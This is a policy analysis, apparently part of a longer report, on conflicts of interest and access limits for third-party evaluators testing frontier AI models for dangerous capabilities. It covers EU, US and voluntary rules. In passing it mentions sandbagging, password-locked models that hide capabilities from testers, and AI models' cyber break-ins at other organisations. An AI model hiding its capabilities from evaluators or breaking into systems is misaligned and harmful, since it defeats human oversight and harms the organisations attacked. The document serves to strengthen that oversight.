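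SecureBio's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how little bargaining power an evaluator can have. OpenAI agreed to five business days but SecureBio got four, according to NPR. SecureBio cut back its assessment to fit. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 business days are often necessary. Even the well-prepared team in the hypothetical fine-tuning schedule needed 15. Refusing OpenAI's money would not have given SecureBio more time. But SecureBio disclosed the shortfall, so depending on a developer for access doesn't always keep an evaluator quiet.

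### The trial in Gujarat

These mechanisms are plausible, but METR's admissions are almost the only direct evidence that they affect reports on AI models. No published experiment appears to have varied who pays an AI evaluator while keeping the test the same, though economists have run such an experiment on pollution auditors.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must have a private auditor measure their pollution every year and report it to the state regulator. Normally the factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested an alternative. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to the alternative and left the other 240 under the normal system.

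The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee above the usual market price. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, pay was higher for the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers'. The engineers also repeated measurements at some factories under the normal system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

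Under the normal system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement alone.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The factories also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

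This is strong evidence because the factories that got the new system were chosen at random. But it can't show how much each change contributed. Assigning auditors at random might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, or the higher fee might have mattered because thorough measurement costs more than factories usually paid.

### Drug trials

Evidence from medicine covers far more studies but is less conclusive about the cause. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 19% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall.

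Companies may sponsor trials mainly when they expect a product to work, which could account for some of the difference. Sloppy methods don't seem to explain it, since the sponsored studies were about as good as the others on standard measures of quality and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias may instead come from earlier choices, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. An evaluator makes similar choices when it picks the training data, method and number of steps for a fine-tuning run. A reader who checked only whether the evaluator carried out the run correctly could miss the effect of these choices.

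### How far the evidence applies to fine-tuning

The situation in Gujarat resembles dangerous-capability testing in some ways, but not in others.

| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Fine-tuning tests of AI models |
|---|---|
| The factory chose and paid the auditor | The developer chooses the evaluator and often offers to pay |
| Everyone knew the legal limit | Developers may keep their thresholds private, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss |
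| An auditor had to report a false number to hide a violation | An evaluator can get a low score by training less |
| Engineers could measure the same chimney again | A second team can train another copy, but nobody knows the model's true limit |
| Hundreds of factories and many auditors | A few leading developers and a few dozen evaluators worldwide |

The problem is worse because a low score is easy to get. An evaluator that wanted to please a developer could buy cheaper examples or stop after one failed run, then accurately report the score. It might not even notice that it was trying less hard than it would for a more demanding client.

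This is hard to catch because there is no true value to check a score against, and a second team that gets no higher score may have missed the same thing as the first. Gujarat's method of paying auditors for accuracy would therefore not work here. Paying for the highest score would reward an evaluator for training on the test questions.

A funder could instead test the evaluators by giving each one a password-locked model whose full ability the funder already knew, and measuring how much of that ability the evaluator recovered. This would be the closest equivalent to sending an engineer back to recheck a chimney's emissions. Evaluators might recognise the test model and try harder on it than on a client's, but the test would at least identify those that can't fine-tune well.

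AI evaluators may also differ from the auditors in Gujarat. Many work for nonprofits whose reputation depends on finding dangers, and they publish criticism of companies they depend on for access, so we can't assume their reports are as unreliable as the normal audits in Gujarat. The trial is better evidence about arrangements in which a company picks and pays its own inspector than about any particular evaluator. It is most relevant to commercial firms that compete for developers' business.

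### Pooled funds and random assignment

With a pooled fund, AI developers would not pay their evaluators directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for a large company at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. Evaluators would also have to rotate off a company after a set period.

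Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory and keep developers and evaluators out of the fund's management. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the fund would pay them for completing the test, whatever they found. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but could not choose one. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto its use. This reserve would be particularly useful for fine-tuning, because the best available check on a low score is to have a second team repeat the work with different data.

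Voluntary funds give evaluators less independence. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board's first six years, but the board relies on Meta to top up the trust. A pool of AI companies' money could have the same problem, since a company unhappy with the results could decline to contribute again.

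Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it only works if there are enough qualified evaluators to choose from. A firm that specialises in hacking can't take SecureBio's place in a virology test. With the five invented evaluators, a random draw of one has a 20% chance of including the evaluator that reaches 74%, and a draw of two has a 40% chance. Assigning two would double the work, however, and a field this small might not have the staff. The fund could give more weight to evaluators that had recovered more of a planted capability.

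Neither remedy solves the problem of access. A fund can pay an evaluator and assign it to a developer, but the developer can still limit the evaluator to four days and refuse to let it fine-tune the model. Unless a law required it to, the developer would have to agree in advance to accept any evaluator the fund assigned, on the same terms as other evaluators.

### Disclosure and bans on other business

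Disclosure is the easiest remedy to adopt now. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators to disclose their financial relationships. It also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors, and a waiting period for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditing. The AEF-1 standard includes questions about conflicts of interest, through which readers can learn about ties like METR's.

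METR's list of supporters names its donors without amounts, while the research group Epoch AI's *Funders* gives dates and amounts for donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI was slower to disclose an earlier tie. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, but Epoch AI revealed this only around the time that OpenAI announced a high score on it in December 2024. Epoch AI later said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the tie earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder.

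Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but doesn't remove the pressure on the person writing it. Lundh and colleagues could compare sponsored drug studies with others only because the sponsors were known, and the sponsored studies still reported more favourable results. A reader who learns that an evaluator gets free credits also can't tell how much that lowered the model's score.

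In their open letter of September 2026, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, Tom's Guide reports. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would seem to count as such business. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its books and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

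The ban would exclude some of the largest firms. Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, so it could not evaluate either company. Other big consultancies probably have such deals too, because their clients want help with AI. Nonprofits would then have to do most of the work. Many of the evaluators who signed the letter would gain from this, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Developers could still use consultancies to check their internal processes, as long as they didn't present the results as independent. The ban seems worth these drawbacks when evaluators are judging whether a developer underestimated a dangerous capability.

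### The cost of large training runs

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Independent funding may not cover the most demanding tests. OpenAI assumed that a gpt-oss attacker would have a seven-figure computing budget. A single run at the top of that range would use almost all of a $10 million contribution to Koivula and Tlaie's fund, leaving little for staff or a second attempt.

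Most useful tests would cost far less. As an example with made-up numbers, suppose specialists write 300 virology examples for supervised fine-tuning, spending two hours on each at $150 an hour. The data would cost $90,000, and a short run on so few examples would probably need only a small fraction of the attacker's computing budget. A well-funded nonprofit could afford this several times a year without help from a developer. The objection therefore applies mainly to large reinforcement learning runs.

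Even an evaluator with $10 million might still need the developer's system and engineers. Accepting this help need not compromise the evaluator's independence if both sides agree on the amount of computing power before the test and the developer can't reduce it in response to early results. The developer would then be providing the computing power as part of access to the model. Free computing credits for an evaluator's other research are closer to income, so it would be better for a pooled fund to pay for those.

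## What laws, codes and standards require

Even an evaluator with independent funding needs the developer's permission to fine-tune a closed model, unless a law or code requires the developer to grant access. The evaluator also needs some protection if it reports that the developer's own elicitation was weak, because the usual contracts make most of the evidence confidential. The EU has the most detailed rules on access and protection. US rules mostly concern whether developers follow their own published safety plans.

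### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Experts appointed by the European Commission wrote a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the rules on testing, which the experts assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

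Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show compliance in another way.

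Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging, and lists fine-tuning as an example. At a minimum, testers have to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. For an open-weight model, that plainly includes fine-tuning. The duty to minimise under-elicitation also applies to closed models, even if the developer argues that its customers can't fine-tune them.

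Under Appendix 3.4, testers should get adequate access to the model. This includes, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, raw outputs and written reasoning, as well as the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. They should also get relevant information about training data and past results, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, which is longer than most developers have reported allowing.

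Fine-tuning isn't on this list of types of access. Access to gradients is closely related, because gradients show how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error, and training uses them to adjust the weights. But an evaluator who can read the gradients can't necessarily change the weights.

Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent external evaluators. Signatories must bring them in as well as testing the model themselves, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that counts as a safe reference. The new model must not score meaningfully higher than the old one on light-weight benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other reason to expect more risk. Testers who only prompt both models could miss a skill that training would bring out in the new one. This exception probably rarely covers flagship models, because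 they usually outscore their predecessors.

The other exception is for a developer that searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and fails to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify having no evaluator to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Requiring this justification is useful because the developer writes the call and could deter evaluators by offering too little access or demanding control over publication.

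### What counts as "appropriate" access

The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. On that reading, evaluators can fine-tune only if developers must meet at least the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability. AL3 might suit a model with a large step change in capabilities, or one whose release depends on the test results.

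Developers can argue for the lowest standard. The Code defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept as the best method. If none of them lets outsiders fine-tune freely, each can cite the others to argue that allowing it isn't best practice. Developers can also cite the Code's instruction to consider the security risks of deeper access, since the experts RUSI consulted rated the ability to change a model as the riskiest kind of access.

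The text better supports the higher standard, at least for capable models. External evaluators must follow all of Appendix 3, including the rule on state-of-the-art elicitation, and they can hardly do so if the developer withholds fine-tuning, one of the main methods. The recitals of the safety chapter also say that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. The experiments with password-locked models showed that prompting can't do this. A developer that argues its model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities would therefore struggle to justify refusing a short supervised fine-tuning run on its own servers. But this is an interpretation, and neither the AI Office nor a court has publicly ruled on it.

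The AI Office is still collecting views on evaluators' access. On 27 November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluations. The topics include what access evaluators should have, for how long, and what they should be free to publish. The call's examples of access include internal-only models, training data and incident records, but not fine-tuning.

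### Reporting weak elicitation in the EU

Under the Code, an evaluator's criticism is more likely to reach the regulator than the public. Signatories must send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time it goes on the market, though the office can allow up to 15 more business days. They must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and what access outside evaluators had, or let the evaluators describe that access to the office directly. The office sees the report unredacted, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove.

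In the invented virology example, the AI Office would learn that the evaluator who reached 55% had no chance to fine-tune the model. It could also do something like a methodology review of the developer's own tests. The report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But these samples wouldn't show whether a training run ended too early, so the office would have to ask for the training records.

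Companies only have to publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The Code provides for evaluators to control the publication of their findings, but it also preserves existing confidentiality obligations, so a contract like the one in OpenAI's published excerpts would probably still bind the evaluator.

The Code's definition of independence may be more useful to evaluators. An independent evaluator must be free from the developer's control in reaching its conclusions, "including through contractual safeguards". A developer that insisted on rewriting those conclusions could breach this requirement. The definition also excludes evaluators who depend on the developer financially or operationally. Read strictly, that could disqualify an evaluator that relies on the developer for free computing credits.

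The Code gives evaluators some protection against retaliation. It lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, that a company doesn't retaliate against people who tell authorities what they learned about systemic risks through work for the company. The wording seems broad enough to cover outside evaluators, and "indirect detrimental action" could include not inviting them back. However, this is one of several examples of a healthy culture, not a separate duty. It also covers reports to authorities more clearly than public ones.

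The AI Office has an anonymous whistleblower tool for people who work with model providers, including contractors, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An evaluator could use it to report that a developer had stopped training too soon. The evaluator might not stay anonymous, because a developer that had let only one outside team test its model on virology could easily guess who had complained.

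### The Commission's power to test models itself

Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without waiting for the developer to choose an evaluator. The Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

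The Commission's access may include a model's weights, its source code and everything the company's employees can use. The articles on access don't name fine-tuning, but the Commission could fine-tune a model with this access. Companies may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, so they could hardly keep a filter that rejected virology data. The Commission can also make them switch off logging that would record its tests.

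When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider their ties to developers, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must also declare their interests, a requirement missing from the March draft. Uuk (2026) criticised that omission on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The European Medicines Agency looks back three years, but Uuk accepted that there are still very few qualified AI evaluators and proposed letting people move straight from developers into evaluation until August 2028, with stricter rules afterwards.

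Some of Uuk's other criticisms still apply. The final rules on evaluations set no minimum length for the tests and don't require the Commission to publish the results. They also don't explicitly mention versions of a model without safety mitigations, although the Commission can demand any part of the model it needs. Outside experts must keep sensitive information confidential. If one of them trained a model past a danger threshold, the Commission could act on the result, but the public might not hear about it.

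The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office had asked the largest companies in these requests how they used external experts, and she described using such experts as an obligation under the Act for very capable models (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes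 com IA* (2026)).

In early November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' break-ins at other organisations. It received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information. There is no public sign that it has used Article 92 to test a model, let alone fine-tune one.

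An open letter from campaigners, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, urges EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations, and if necessary to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories object that the most demanding obligations rest on what companies say about themselves. Staffing may be an obstacle. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The experts who wrote the Code's safety chapter had recommended expanding the AI safety unit to 100.

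### Illinois and California

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, which will require large frontier developers to have an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028. The clause that Charnock and colleagues quote in their paper on embedded assessments requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which is narrower than the audits for "catastrophic risk assessments" that Kalkar and colleagues describe. One of the Section's requirements is to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

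Checking whether a developer followed its framework is different from testing its model. Suppose the developer of the virology model had promised to test it with expert-written prompts and to hold it back if it scored 70% or higher. The model scored 52%, and the developer kept good records. An auditor would find full compliance, even though another team could have trained the model to score 74%.

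A compliance audit can still reveal that a developer has broken a commitment. For example, an auditor with access to internal records could answer Steven Adler's question about whether OpenAI was keeping its commitment to test model versions trained for a dangerous task. The auditor could check this only if the commitment was still in OpenAI's framework when the audits began. Auditing developers against their own commitments also gives them a reason to promise less.

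None of California's relevant laws gives outsiders a right to train a model. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to say in their reports on new models how far third-party evaluators were involved. Its whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of the developer, so outside evaluators can't rely on them.

In September 2026, California also passed SB 813, which lets organisations apply for state designation as independent verification organisations by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. These measures could make it easier to find a qualified evaluator, but developers don't have to hire one. Connecticut approved a similar pilot scheme in May for up to five such organisations.

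### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. The assessors would verify that the developer was mitigating catastrophic risks, which they could do by testing models or by inspecting safeguards and records. How much the bill would help evaluators fine-tune models would therefore depend on the access that came with the licence.

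The timetable is also a weakness, because an assessor who came twice a year could easily arrive after a release. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September. Licensing would not remove political pressure either, since the Commerce Department also houses CAISI. The bill is still a proposal, and if the current Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

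The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a separate discussion draft from June, would have CAISI license most organisations that assess frontier models for catastrophic risk.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and does not specify how independent evaluations should work. A company could therefore comply by letting evaluators prompt its model for a few days and approving their report itself.

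### The AEF-1 standard and developers' own frameworks

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside testing. One condition, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". AEF-1 also advises developers to offer evaluators fine-tuning where users can fine-tune the model.

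That advice suits open-weight models and those with a public fine-tuning service, because it ensures that safety evaluators can do at least as much to a model as customers can. For other closed models, it is too weak. An evaluator testing whether such a model lacks a capability could instead rely on the general requirement for sufficient access, because prompting alone isn't enough for that test.

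AEF-1 isn't binding on developers, but it gives evaluators a published minimum to compare with cases like SecureBio's four days of access to GPT-6 Astra.

Developers have the most freedom under their own frameworks. In the passages that Charnock and colleagues collected, Anthropic promises evaluations "internally and by external parties as appropriate", OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible", and Google DeepMind will use external evaluations "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate".

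Some flexibility is reasonable, since a small update may not need weeks of outside testing. But these frameworks lack the Code's definition of "appropriate", so the developer decides what the word means. This also weakens the Illinois audits, because an auditor could hardly find that OpenAI had broken a promise to use outsiders when feasible if OpenAI said it hadn't been feasible. Developers could make the promise checkable by stating which results would trigger outside fine-tuning, such as a score within 20 points of a danger threshold.

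The table compares the texts. A dash means that the provisions discussed here don't cover the item.

| Text and status | Fine-tuning by outsiders | Model version | Time | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary; in use) | Arguably required for capable models; not named in the list of access | Fewest safety mitigations, as appropriate | At least 20 business days for most tests | No financial, operational or management dependence | Evaluator keeps control, subject to confidentiality |
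| EU rules on Commission evaluations (binding; no known use) | Possible through access to weights | Any element the Commission needs | No minimum | Commission considers ties over at least 12 months; experts declare interests | No duty to publish results |
| Illinois SB 315 (binding; audits from 2028) | — | — | Annual audit | Independent third party | — |
| California SB 53 (binding) | — | — | — | — | Developer reports how far outsiders were involved |
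| California SB 813 (voluntary designation) | — | — | — | Required for designation | — |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | — | — | Assessment every six months | Licensed assessor | — |
| White House accord (voluntary) | — | — | — | "Independent", without details | — |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Advised where users can fine-tune | Access sufficient for the test | 20 business days often necessary | Questions about conflicts of interest | — |
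| Developers' frameworks (self-imposed) | — | — | — | Outside testing where the developer considers it appropriate or feasible | — |
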